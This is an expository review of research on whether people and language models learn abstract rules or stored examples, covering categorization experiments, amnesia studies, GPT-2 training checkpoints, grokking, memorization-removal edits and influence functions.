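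A model that ignores the instruction still gets the first sum right, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model has understood. A better check is to ask what comes after 28 in base 9, which is 30. But the addition may still be harder than usual for a model that knows this. An experimenter can test for this difficulty by comparing base 9 with an equally unfamiliar task that has the same number of steps but no well-known answer to interfere.

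Training can also help show whether a model does badly at a task because the task is hard or because the model has had too little practice. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on base 9 and base 10 problems. When they removed problems at random, it got the missing ones right in both bases, but when they removed a block of problems, it made errors within that block in both bases. So base 9 isn't too hard for such a network if it gets enough practice. Because GPT-2 made no errors in either base after the random removals, though, the experiment couldn't detect a small difference in difficulty.

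If a model without practice in base 9 scores poorly there, it isn't using a rule that works equally well in any base, but it may still be using a rule. Most people understand base 9 once somebody explains it, but they are slower and make more mistakes than in base 10 because they have had so little practice with its single-digit sums. A good score shows that the model isn't reciting base-10 answers, but the model may still be relying on similar training examples, since base-9 arithmetic appears in textbooks and on the internet.

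Names are easier to change without changing the difficulty, and researchers often change them in benchmark questions to check for contamination. Gray's second experiment used chains of two logical or arithmetic operations, with one of the 49 possible pairs missing from training. Small transformers did better on the missing pairs than methods that rely on similarity. Gray then replaced the operations' names with arbitrary letters. Accuracy stayed about the same on three of the four pairs that Gray examined closely and rose by 10.6 points on the other, probably by chance.

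This is expected of networks that start with no information about any symbol, for which "XOR" is as arbitrary as "Q". A pretrained language model was trained on many programs and explanations containing "XOR", so renaming the operation could remove useful information as well as a misleading resemblance. Defining the new name in the prompt reduces this problem. If the model can reproduce the definition correctly but still does worse with the new name, its performance depends partly on the familiar name.

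## Whether learners acquire examples or abstractions first

Tests with invented words, missing examples or changed symbols measure what a learner can do after training. By then, a learner that started with a rule and later memorized the examples may answer just like one that did the reverse. Researchers have therefore also tested people and language models repeatedly during learning. If a learner treats the members of a category alike before it can tell them apart, it seems to have acquired abstract knowledge first. If it knows particular members first, it probably built any abstraction from them.

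### From prototypes to exemplars

Most categorization experiments had used about four items per category, which are easy to memorize, and had fitted models only to answers from the end of training. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, suspected that this was why psychologists had found so much evidence for exemplars, so they used larger categories and fitted models to every stage of training.

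In each of two experiments, 32 students learned to sort 14 nonsense words into two groups of seven. Each group had a prototype, such as "gafuzi" for one and "wysero" for the other. The remaining words combined letters from both prototypes, each in its original position, as in "wafuzi". Half the students learned groups in which every word shared at least four of its six letters with its own prototype. The other half learned groups that each included one exception, a word that shared five letters with the other group's prototype.

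Smith and Minda fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student's answers in every block of 56 trials. The table shows each model's average error, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Experiment and groups | First 168 trials, prototype / exemplar | Last 168 trials, prototype / exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 392 trials, with exceptions | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.41 (not significant) |
| 392 trials, no exceptions | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.33 (not significant) |
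| 560 trials, with exceptions | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.30 |
| 560 trials, no exceptions | No reliable difference | 0.43 / 0.20 |

The prototype model had an early advantage in three of the four cases, and the exemplar model had a clear late advantage after the longer training. When Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes, the prototype model fitted them better than the exemplar model did by only 0.07, about the same as its early advantage of 0.065 in the shorter experiment. So the students could have started out relying entirely on prototypes, even though the early differences look small.

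They could also have started with blurry memories of the words. The exemplar model in this comparison had no response scaling (γ), which makes a learner's choices more consistent. For the groups with exceptions, equal attention and a low sensitivity of c = 3 give these probabilities of a correct answer:

| Learner | Prototype | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| GCM, γ = 1 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GCM, γ = 3 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
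| Prototype model without guessing | 1.00 | 0.17 |

With γ = 3, an exemplar learner with low sensitivity behaves much like a prototype learner. If its sensitivity then rises, it begins to get the exceptions right. In Smith and Minda's own fits, sensitivity rose steadily during training, which supports Nosofsky and Johansen's argument that an exemplar model can reproduce the apparent shift from prototypes to exemplars.

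Smith and Minda also considered whether the students had begun with simple rules about one or two letters. These rules fitted far worse than prototypes, with average errors between 0.88 and 1.70. But the rule models did not allow for lapses, so they fitted poorly whenever a student who was still learning made a mistake.

### Whether practice replaces rules

In *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (2006), Jeffrey Rouder and Roger Ratcliff proposed that people begin with rules and later shift to exemplars. They reviewed experiments in which people used rules for items that are easy to confuse, such as lines of different lengths, and exemplars for distinct items, such as words and objects. Somebody who can't tell a 50-millimeter line from a 52-millimeter one will have trouble retrieving the right memory, but can still judge whether the line is long. In their account,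 people gradually learn which features tell the items apart, and can then store the items as exemplars and classify new ones without the rule.

Mark Johansen and Thomas Palmeri reported in 2002 that their participants first generalized by a single feature and later by similarity to the training items. Donald Homa and colleagues had argued the opposite in 1981, that people rely more on abstractions as they gain experience with a category.

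A later experiment with 190 university students tested the effect of practice, using the imaginary builders and diggers from Allen and Brooks's task. Students could see the rule throughout. They practiced on 8 or 20 animals, for a total of 40 or 240 trials, and then classified eight new animals. Each new animal differed from a practiced twin, in its spots for some students and in its body shape for others. Half of the new animals (the critical animals) belonged to the opposite category from their twins.

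Students' error rate was 38 percentage points higher on critical animals than on control animals when body shape differed, and 12 points higher when spots differed. This gap was larger for students who had practiced on 8 animals than for those who had seen 20 animals twice each. Increasing practice on the same 8 animals from 5 rounds to 30 made students worse on critical animals relative to those animals' practiced twins, so they were remembering the practiced animals better. But the gap between critical and control animals was already there after 40 trials and didn't reliably grow with more practice. Students also kept using the rule, since their error rate on critical animals didn't exceed 50% in any condition.

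Many students seem to have used both the rule and remembered examples on the same trial. The 68 who classified every critical animal correctly must have been following the rule, but they took 1,685 milliseconds on critical animals and 1,422 on control animals. Part of this delay may come from the extra checking that critical animals require, the problem that Thibaut and Gelaes found in the original design. The experiment is good evidence that people can practice a rule and still remember examples, and that remembering examples needn't stop them from using the rule. It can't show whether people acquire rules or examples first on their own, because the students received the rule at the start.

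The order of training items can also determine whether a person finds a rule. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues with categories that people could learn from either a color pattern or a spatial relation. Those identified as rule learners by another task found the relation when items from the same category usually came one after another, but relied on the colors when the categories alternated more often. Exemplar learners relied on the colors in both cases. Averaging over both kinds of learners could suggest a learning sequence that few individuals follow.

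### Verb classes in GPT-2

Researchers can save copies of a language model throughout training and test each copy without teaching it anything. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested 450 copies of GPT-2 small to find out whether it learns verbs one at a time or in classes. The model is a 2019 design with 12 layers, and the copies came from a training run of 400,000 steps.

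Verbs such as "give" and "sell" often come before "to the" and a recipient, such as "public" or "family". Verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", come before "to the" and a place, such as "airport" or "scene". Jian and Manning gave GPT-2 thousands of sentence beginnings from Wikipedia that ended just before the noun, and recorded the probability of every possible next token. They averaged these probabilities for each verb. They then measured how far apart two verbs were by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their averages P and Q:

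D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The divergence is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for predictions with nothing in common.

A model has learned something about individual verbs when verbs in the same class begin to diverge, and something about a class when its members are reliably closer to each other than to verbs of the other class. Jian and Manning tested for this closeness with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the distances.

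For the giving and motion verbs, the difference between classes appeared about 50 steps before differences within them. For a second pair of classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both followed by "with the", the two kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Individual verbs continued to diverge until the end of training, long after the difference between classes had peaked. In two further tests, on transitive verbs and relative clauses, class differences also appeared as soon as any differences between items did.

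However, these abstractions were fairly narrow. GPT-2 began to treat relative clauses differently from other clauses around step 950 for verbs like "speak", but only around step 1,900 for verbs like "give". If it had learned a general rule for relative clauses, it should have applied the rule to both groups of verbs at once.

Jian and Manning also built a baseline that learns only from examples. For each verb, it counts the words that occur nearby in GPT-2's training text. In this baseline, verbs first diverged in their own ways, and the classes became distinct only later. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 is biased toward learning abstractions first.

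### Either order from pure memorizers

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. They simulated learners that keep a separate count of words for each verb and never use one verb's count to make predictions about another. After n words, the learner's probability for word t is

P(t) = (count of t + k) / (n + k·V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The learner behaves as if it had already seen every word k times before training began. With a small k, the first few real words change its predictions a great deal. With a large k, they hardly matter.

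The simulations had 71 verbs in two classes and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words, some shared by all verbs, some shared by its class and some largely its own. Houghton and Kapatsinski ran 5,400 simulations for each value of k. The third column below shows the effect of k by giving the number of words that two verbs must each receive before their divergence exceeds 0.01, if all these words are different.

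| k | Imaginary words per verb (k·V) | Real words needed | Runs with items first | Runs with classes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 3 | 98.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 20 | 40.6% | 40.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 63 | 17.0% | 70.3% |

In the remaining runs, both differences appeared at the same measurement or neither appeared. The learners had no representation of a class and no way to form one, but they still seemed to learn classes first when k was large.

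This happens because the test for classes depends only on which distances are larger, while the test for items requires a distance of a certain size. Jian and Manning had identified the onsets from plots, so Houghton and Kapatsinski had to define them. They counted a class difference once 10% of the verbs passed the Mann–Whitney test, and an item difference once the average divergence within classes stayed above 0.01.

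If the distances are 0.001 within classes and 0.002 between them, the class test can already succeed, but the item test fails because 0.001 is below the threshold. All the information about individual verbs may still be present, since the distances within classes aren't zero.

A learner without any random variation makes this especially clear. Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated one that moves smoothly from equal probabilities for all words to each verb's true probabilities:

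P = (1 − α)·(equal probabilities) + α·(true probabilities)

While α is small, every distance grows roughly in proportion to α². If α triples, the distances in the example increase about ninefold, to 0.009 and 0.018. Their order never changes, so the class test can succeed almost from the start, while the item test can succeed only later. This learner showed classes first in 85% of runs and items first in 12%. The exceptions mostly involved verbs whose preferences differed a lot individually but little by class.

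### How the simulations compare with the original baseline

The baseline with the opposite result also used k = 0.5, but the effect of k depends on the size of the vocabulary. In the simulations, k = 0.5 adds 500 imaginary words per verb. If Jian and Manning's counts covered all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, it added about 25,000, as k = 25 would in the simulations. A learner that insensitive should show classes first, but the baseline showed items first.

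Differences in verb frequency could explain part of the mismatch. When Houghton and Kapatsinski made some verbs much more frequent than others, the order reversed only at a k between 3 and 5, or 3,000 to 5,000 imaginary words, which is still far below 25,000. The baseline may have counted fewer distinct words, or real verbs may have more idiosyncratic preferences than the simulated ones. Jian and Manning also judged the baseline by its average distances, not by timing the two onsets.

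Houghton and Kapatsinski haven't reproduced the original baseline at a matching setting, but their objection doesn't depend on doing so. One kind of memorizer that shows classes first is enough to prove that the order of onsets can't establish abstraction.

Jian and Manning also had evidence that doesn't require an onset. They tracked particular nouns and found that the probability of "family", for instance, rose and fell together across the giving verbs early in training. But separate counts for "give" and "sell" could also change together, because both verbs often occur with "family".

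The simulated learners are exemplar models only in a loose sense. They are closer to verbatim lookup with smoothing, because they don't compare verbs and so can't use a new verb's resemblance to known ones to predict anything about it. A GCM-like learner could show classes first in another way, if it started with a low sensitivity that blurred similar verbs together and became more sensitive later. Smith and Minda's students may have done the same.

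Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that GPT-2 resembles a learner with a high k, because transformers pull their estimates for individual words toward the average of similar words. This pooling would suppress the idiosyncrasies of early examples, but it would also mean that GPT-2 uses information about some verbs to make predictions about others, which the simulated memorizers can't do. They reply that pooling can result from overlapping representations, without a separate representation of a class.

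They also doubt that it makes sense to ask which comes first for such representations. Part of knowing how "give" behaves is knowing that a recipient often follows it, which also makes "give" similar to "sell" and different from "go". If a network stores both facts in the same weights, learning the verb and learning its class may not be separate events that can be put in order.

### Comparing memory with a known grammar

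The two kinds of knowledge are easier to separate in an invented language, because the experimenter knows exactly what follows from the grammar. In addition to the transformers that learned which tokens follow which, Wang and colleagues trained others on a language with 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one token from each of categories A to E, in that order, with a token from category U at either the beginning or the end. Half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations appeared in training, each with every U token in both positions, for a total of a million sentences.

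Wang and colleagues measured how well a model had learned a sentence by taking −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, expressed in bits. A model that has learned nothing gives all 60 tokens the same probability in each of the six positions. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which combinations appeared in training, narrows the possibilities to two orders, with ten possible tokens in each position.

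| Knowledge | Bits per training sentence | Difference from no knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6·log₂ 60 = 35.44 | 0 |
| The grammar only | log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 | −14.51 |
| Exactly which sentences were in training | log₂(10⁶) = 19.93 | −15.51 |

A model that uses only its knowledge of the grammar can't score below −14.51 on average. A model that scores lower on training sentences must have retained something about those particular sentences. This can improve its score by at most 1 bit per sentence, because training included half of all possible combinations. But its score on sentences it hasn't seen can worsen without limit.

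Early on, the scores for training sentences and unseen sentences fell together toward −14.51 in all three sizes of transformer. The smallest then stayed near −14.51 on both. The largest fell below −14.51 on training sentences and became much worse on unseen ones. By the end, it gave nearly every training sentence a higher probability than nearly every unseen sentence. The middle-sized transformer gave the training sentence the higher probability in about 88% of comparisons.

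The models' improved scores on unseen sentences are better, more direct evidence for early generalization than the order of two onsets. They don't show that the models learned a rule, since exemplar generalization could also have brought the scores to −14.51.

Wang and colleagues also gave their earlier models artificial tokens that were not in the training text. They averaged the internal vectors of all 50 tokens in group M, which tokens from group N always follow. Early in training, the models predicted an N token after this average, much as Posner and Keele's participants recognized an unseen average of dot patterns. The largest model later lost this ability, although it still gave a high probability to N tokens after real M tokens. By then it had gone through its 8,000 training sentences about 4,000 times, far more often than large language models normally repeat most of their training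 text.

### Capacity and delayed generalization

John Morris and colleagues proposed a different account. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a model first memorizes its training data and begins to generalize only when it runs out of capacity. Morris and colleagues estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight, using random data, which has no patterns to generalize.

This estimate fits the later part of Wang and colleagues' results surprisingly well. Recording which half of the 100,000 combinations appeared in training takes about 100,000 bits. Judging by their dimensions, the three transformers had roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 210,000 weights, so they could have stored about 7,000, 100,000 and 750,000 bits. The smallest had far too little capacity and stayed near the grammar's baseline, while the largest had more than enough and memorized the most.

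The early part of the results doesn't fit the capacity account, because the largest transformer generalized first even though it could have stored every combination. The disagreement may be partly about what "first" means. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on increasingly large data sets and found that generalization took over once the data exceeded capacity. Their comparison shows more about which data sets lead to generalization than about the order of events within one training run.

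In some training runs, memorization clearly comes first. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that small transformers could answer the arithmetic problems in their training data long before they could answer new ones. On modular division, accuracy on the training problems was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on new problems took close to a million steps to catch up. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

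The tasks probably explain much of the difference in whether models learned examples or abstractions first. Wang and colleagues' models could learn the order of the categories from simple statistics that thousands of sentences supported, while memorizing combinations took a lot of capacity. In the arithmetic tasks, the training set was small enough to memorize quickly, and a model can learn little about the general method from individual problems. Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero, helped generalization, whereas Wang and colleagues did not use it.

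Even in grokking, the general method may develop earlier than it appears to. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that the mechanism for solving new problems grew gradually while accuracy on those problems was still poor. Accuracy improved suddenly only later, as the network lost its memorized answers. Accuracy on new problems is therefore a late sign of this kind of learning, much as a divergence threshold can be a late sign that a learner knows individual verbs.

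### Learning a rule and isolated facts together

A network can start one kind of learning before it finishes the other. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyzed a task that requires both. Each item is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most items, a rule sets the label by multiplying each number by a fixed weight, adding the results and taking the sign. The remaining items are "facts" whose random labels the learner can only memorize. The learner isn't told which items are which. The researchers test it on the facts it has seen and on new items that follow the rule.

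A learner that has learned only the rule gets about half the facts right by chance. A linear network, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, could reduce its error on the facts by fitting the training labels more closely, but its error on new items then rose. No setting of the penalty on large weights gave low error on both the facts and the new items.

Kernel methods, which add up weighted similarities to the training examples, could do better. In this task, the errors depend on the similarity measure in the same way as if it were

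K = a·ρ + b·ρ²

where ρ is the overlap between two items. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For lists of 10,000 numbers, unrelated items typically overlap by about 0.01 in either direction, so ρ² is only about 0.0001. The ρ² part therefore contributes almost nothing for a new item. When a training item comes back, however, ρ² is 1, and this part can correct the rule's answer for that item alone. Meanwhile, the small contributions from the ρ part add up over thousands of examples to an approximation of the rule. One similarity measure thus supports something close to a rule and something close to verbatim lookup.

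The balance between a and b affects how well this works. Farné and colleagues compared two kernels, called ReLU and erf after the functions they come from. The ratio of b to a is about 0.36 for ReLU and 0.09 for erf. When 10% of the items were facts, the ReLU kernel could memorize nearly all of them and still do well on new items, while the erf kernel couldn't do both. The comparison used so few examples that even the best possible learner would have misclassified 20% of new items.

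The analysis describes networks at the end of training, so it doesn't predict which kind of knowledge appears first. Its rule is also much simpler than anything in a language. But the trade-off also appeared when the task used photographs instead of artificial items. Fixed kernels could remember the facts only by losing some accuracy on new items. Deeper networks, which learn their own measure of similarity, remembered the facts and generalized better.

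## Recognition, damage and stated reasons as evidence of mechanism

A learner that knows both a general pattern and many particular items could store them in one memory system or two, and its answers to test items may be the same either way. Researchers have therefore also checked which training items a learner remembers, what it loses when damaged, which training examples affected an answer, and whether the reasons it gives are the real ones.

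### People who categorize but don't recognize

In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire used dot patterns like those of Posner and Keele to test people with amnesia, whose brain damage leaves them with poor memory for recent events. Participants saw 40 distortions of one hidden prototype and pointed to the center dot of each. They learned only afterwards that these patterns formed a category, and then judged whether each of 84 test patterns belonged to it. The patients were right 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and people with normal memory did not do significantly better.

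In a separate recognition test, participants saw five patterns eight times each and later had to tell them from five new ones. The patients did significantly worse than the other participants. In 1995 Squire and Knowlton reported a more extreme case, a profoundly amnesic man known as E.P. He categorized patterns with 61.1% accuracy but recognized studied patterns no better than chance. Squire and Knowlton concluded that people have one memory system for particular items, which amnesia damages, and another for categories, which it spares.

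Exemplar theorists already had reason to doubt this inference, because the same memories can give different results on classification and recognition tasks. Nosofsky's 1988 paper *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* reanalyzed an experiment in which participants learned to sort descriptions of people into two clubs. They were most confident when assigning a prototype they had never seen to a club, but most confident of having seen certain descriptions that had occurred often in training. Other psychologists had taken this result as evidence that people store abstractions as well as examples.

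Nosofsky's exemplar model reproduced both results by using total similarity for recognition and relative similarity for categorization. It put the unseen prototype in its club with a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a frequent description. But the prototype's total similarity to everything in memory was 5.5, compared with 14.9 for the frequent description.

### One blurred memory

Nosofsky and Safa Zaki used this idea to explain amnesia in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* (1998). They assumed that patients with amnesia store the same exemplars as people without it, but with lower sensitivity, so that different patterns seem more alike. The best-fitting sensitivity was 2.99 for patients and 5.18 for people without amnesia.

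A simplified version of their model shows why recognition suffers more. Suppose people rate the similarity of two patterns from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), and the model raises each rating to the power c to get a similarity. New members of the category have an average rating of 0.5 with the studied patterns, and unrelated patterns have 0.4. The probability of answering "yes", whether to "is this a member?" or to "have you seen this?", is

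P(yes) = T / (T + k)

where T is the item's total similarity to the studied patterns and k sets how cautious the learner is. If k makes both kinds of error equally common, the accuracies are as follows.

| Task | c = 5.18 | c = 2.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Categorization | 64% | 58% |
| Recognition | 83% | 66% |

A studied pattern matches itself perfectly at any sensitivity, but at the lower sensitivity new patterns resemble the studied ones much more, so the perfect match stands out less. Recognition falls by 17 points and categorization by only 6, and a study of a few patients could easily miss a 6-point drop. Zaki's 2004 meta-analysis found that patients do categorize somewhat worse than other people.

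Nosofsky and Zaki also reproduced the pattern in people with normal memory by testing them after a delay. Randall Jamieson and colleagues reproduced it with strings from an artificial grammar, as Curtis (2017) describes in *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*. The researchers gave some people six seconds to study each string and others a tenth of a second. Both groups classified new strings about equally well, but the group with less study time recognized fewer of the old ones.

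Smith and Minda objected in 2001 that Nosofsky and Zaki had taken their similarity ratings from people who had just done the categorization task. Those people might have learned the prototype, which could have influenced their ratings. When Smith and Minda instead calculated similarity from the positions of the dots, the exemplar model fitted poorly. Curtis avoided this problem by representing the patterns as lists of random numbers, and a different exemplar model again produced the dissociation. The same model largely failed at completing the beginnings of words, another task that amnesic patients do well. So a single memory system can explain this dissociation, but it hasn't explained everything that amnesia spares.

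### Learning the category during the test

E.P.'s results are harder to explain with a blurred memory, because he recognized nothing. Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, suggested that he might not have needed any memory of the study phase. About half the test patterns were distortions of one prototype and so resembled each other, while the rest were random. Someone who noticed the similar patterns during the test could treat them as the category.

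*Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* checked this with students who had studied no patterns. The students identified words on a screen, and the experimenters then told them, falsely, that dot patterns had flashed by too quickly to notice. The students still categorized with 60.4% accuracy, almost exactly the same as the amnesic patients and E.P., and accepted 71% of prototypes but only 37% of random patterns. Their recognition was at chance, since there was nothing to recognize.

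Knowlton and Squire had included a similar control group, which performed at chance, but they had told those participants only to imagine having seen patterns. Palmeri and Flanery think this left the participants doubting that the task was possible, since they tended to reject every pattern. In a further experiment, 88 students each got a new set of patterns, and actually studying the patterns improved recognition but not categorization.

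People also seem able to learn from items they later recognize poorly. In 2006 Andrea Bozoki and colleagues used drawings of imaginary animals to compare categorization with and without a study phase in people with mild Alzheimer's disease. The patients categorized better after studying, and gained about as much as healthy people of the same age. Either a separate system for categories or a blurred exemplar memory could produce this result.

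### Items that a model cannot recite

A common memory test for language models is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. A failure doesn't show that the passage had no influence. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each of the next 48 tokens right, and errors are independent. It will get all 48 right only about 9% of the time, although it has clearly learned a great deal about the passage. Training on a benchmark question could likewise improve a model's answers to that question and similar ones without the model being able to recite it.

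Palmeri and Flanery's experiment also suggests that a model can learn from the test questions themselves if a prompt contains several related ones, so a good score may not come from its training data.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) distinguish recitation, the memorization of passages that occur many times in training, from recollection, the memorization of rare ones. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, training on other text tended to undo what a model had learned about recited passages, which could explain why models need so many repetitions to keep them. If a model can't recite a passage at the end of training, it may therefore have learned the passage earlier and partly lost it.

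### Removing the weights used for recitation

Researchers can damage a language model much more precisely than an accident or disease damages a brain. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing attention heads that contributed little to predicting ordinary text. Removing about 61% of the heads in GPT-2 XL cut the number of passages it could recite from 5,590 to 315, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. The improvement is less surprising because the heads were chosen based on performance on that kind of text. Removing heads at random also reduced recitation, but made the model much worse at predicting text.

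Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested what else a model loses when it loses its memorized passages. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change in some direction. Suppose one direction matters only to a single memorized passage, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for 9,999 others. Its average curvature is 0.01. A direction that helps a little with every passage might have a curvature of 1 for each, averaging 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore likely to hold information about particular passages.

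Merullo and colleagues split the weight matrices of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, into components and ranked them by average curvature. In three of the later layers, they kept the components that made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest. The share of a set of memorized training passages that the model could recite fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a set of famous quotations that wasn't used to choose the edit, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit did some general harm.

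The model's abilities suffered very unequally.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

One of the logic tasks required the model to apply the rules of an invented language described in the prompt. The edit thus mostly preserved the model's ability to use information in the prompt but damaged its recall of information stored in its weights. Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, but accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

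The result for mathematics is surprising because people usually count it as reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model could still plan the solution but failed to add the numbers correctly. It wrote out the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260.

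### Whether one system could lose these abilities unequally

A single kind of damage can affect some tasks more than others, as Nosofsky and Zaki argued in their reply to Knowlton and Squire. Such a difference therefore doesn't show that language models have a memory system, which arithmetic uses, and a separate reasoning system.

If the edit makes the model less precise, so that it has a 93% chance of getting right each token that must be exact, whatever the task, then accuracy would fall to 93% of its original level on answers that depend on one such token, 70% on answers that depend on five, and 3% on a passage of 48. These figures are close to those for open-book questions, mathematics and recitation, respectively. The 93% was chosen to fit, and nobody has counted how many exact tokens each task requires. Still, the example shows that the order in the table doesn't require two systems.

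Some of Merullo and colleagues' results show more than a general loss of precision. They measured how strongly different kinds of text activate the components, and this roughly predicted which tasks the model would do worse on. The low-curvature components responded more to arithmetic than to ordinary text, as they did to memorized passages. But the differences were of degree. In one layer, the lower half of the components responded only about 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, so the two kinds of text largely share the same weights. Merullo and colleagues therefore describe a spectrum of tasks rather than two separate systems.

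A stronger test would look for an edit that does the opposite, destroying logical reasoning while leaving recitation intact. Together, the two edits would rule out explanations in which every task depends on one quantity, such as precision, and tasks differ only in how much they need. They still might not establish two systems, since parts of one network can specialize.

The edit also doesn't show whether the model used rules or stored examples. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the components they removed might contain a precise method of calculation rather than memorized sums. The edit could damage a learner that adds by an exact rule just as badly as one that has stored thousands of answers.

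### Tracing an answer to its training data

Experimenters can find out whether a particular example affected a person's answer by giving other people a different example. Thibaut and Gelaes did this with imaginary animals and found that errors on a new animal depended on the label of the similar animal people had practiced on. The equivalent for a language model would be to retrain it without a given document and compare the answers, but doing this for millions of documents would cost far too much.

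Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If f is the probability the model gives to some answer, or its logarithm, the estimated effect of giving document z slightly more weight in training is

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where L(z) is the model's error on the document. Training on the document moves the weights in the direction −∇L(z). The matrix H describes the curvature of the error over all the training data, and its inverse adjusts the movement for resistance from the rest of the data. Multiplying by ∇f gives the effect of the movement on the answer. A document has a large influence if it would move weights on which the answer depends. For large models, researchers approximate H in much the same way as Merullo and colleagues did.

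The estimate describes the effect of a small change in a document's weight, so it can miss the effect of removing the document altogether. For example, the tiny network that learned the color rule fits all three training shapes exactly, so none of them changes the weights any further, and every influence is zero. But if we train the network from the start without the purple diamond, its weights become 0.5 and −0.5, and its output for the green circle falls from 1 to 0, halfway between "dax" and "fep". The purple diamond therefore determined the answer, even though its measured influence was zero. Large language models don't fit their training text this perfectly, but a document with low influence may still have been important.

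Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare how two language models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, answer factual and mathematical questions. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. The mathematical questions were simple, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and zero. The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, whereas different factual questions depended mostly on different documents.

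This finding is good evidence against the crudest exemplar process, which copies the answer to the most similar stored problem. It isn't conclusive, because 5 million documents are a small part of the training data and the answers could have been elsewhere. It is also less useful for choosing between a rule and a more abstract exemplar process. Suppose a model has seen a worked solution for the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8), and now gets the points (2, 5) and (6, 13). It could have learned from many such solutions to divide the change in height by the change in width, or it could retain something like the earlier solution and substitute the new numbers. Documents that show the procedure would influence the answer in both cases.

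Hahn and Chater's warning that abstract representations alone aren't evidence of rules applies directly here. Influence functions also concern how training produced the weights. If someone learned long division from a textbook's examples, every later answer depends on having seen those examples, even if they never think of them again.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Looking inside the network gives more direct evidence about how it computes an answer. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) traced the parts of several language models, including Llama 3 8B, that affected their answers to short arithmetic problems. They found many individual neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, rather than a single procedure like column addition. One neuron, for example, was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more probable. Others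 responded to the last digit or to the range of one of the numbers in the problem. No neuron was accurate alone, but many of them at once made the right answer more probable.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In Hahn and Chater's terms, a neuron of this kind is closer to a rule than to an exemplar, because its pattern covers many problems and is more abstract than any of them. The model would then resemble the Minimal Generalization Learner in having many narrow rules instead of one general rule. Even if it doesn't compare new sums with stored ones, it could fail on a block of sums missing from its training, as GPT-2 did in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because it might never have formed heuristics for that block.

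Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found a more systematic structure in similar models, which represented each number as a point on a kind of spiral. The point encodes the number's size and its position in repeating cycles, such as the cycle of last digits. Adding two numbers then amounts to combining their rotations. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds to position in the last-digit cycle would look like a heuristic for last digits. Merullo and colleagues cite both accounts and don't claim that their edit can distinguish between them.

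### Reasons that people and models give

Asking learners how they reached an answer may not reveal the mechanism, because people can sincerely report a rule that had little to do with their answers. Arthur Reber asked this in 1967 of people who had learned an artificial grammar. Curtis reports that when people in such experiments do state rules, the rules fit neither the grammar nor their own judgments.

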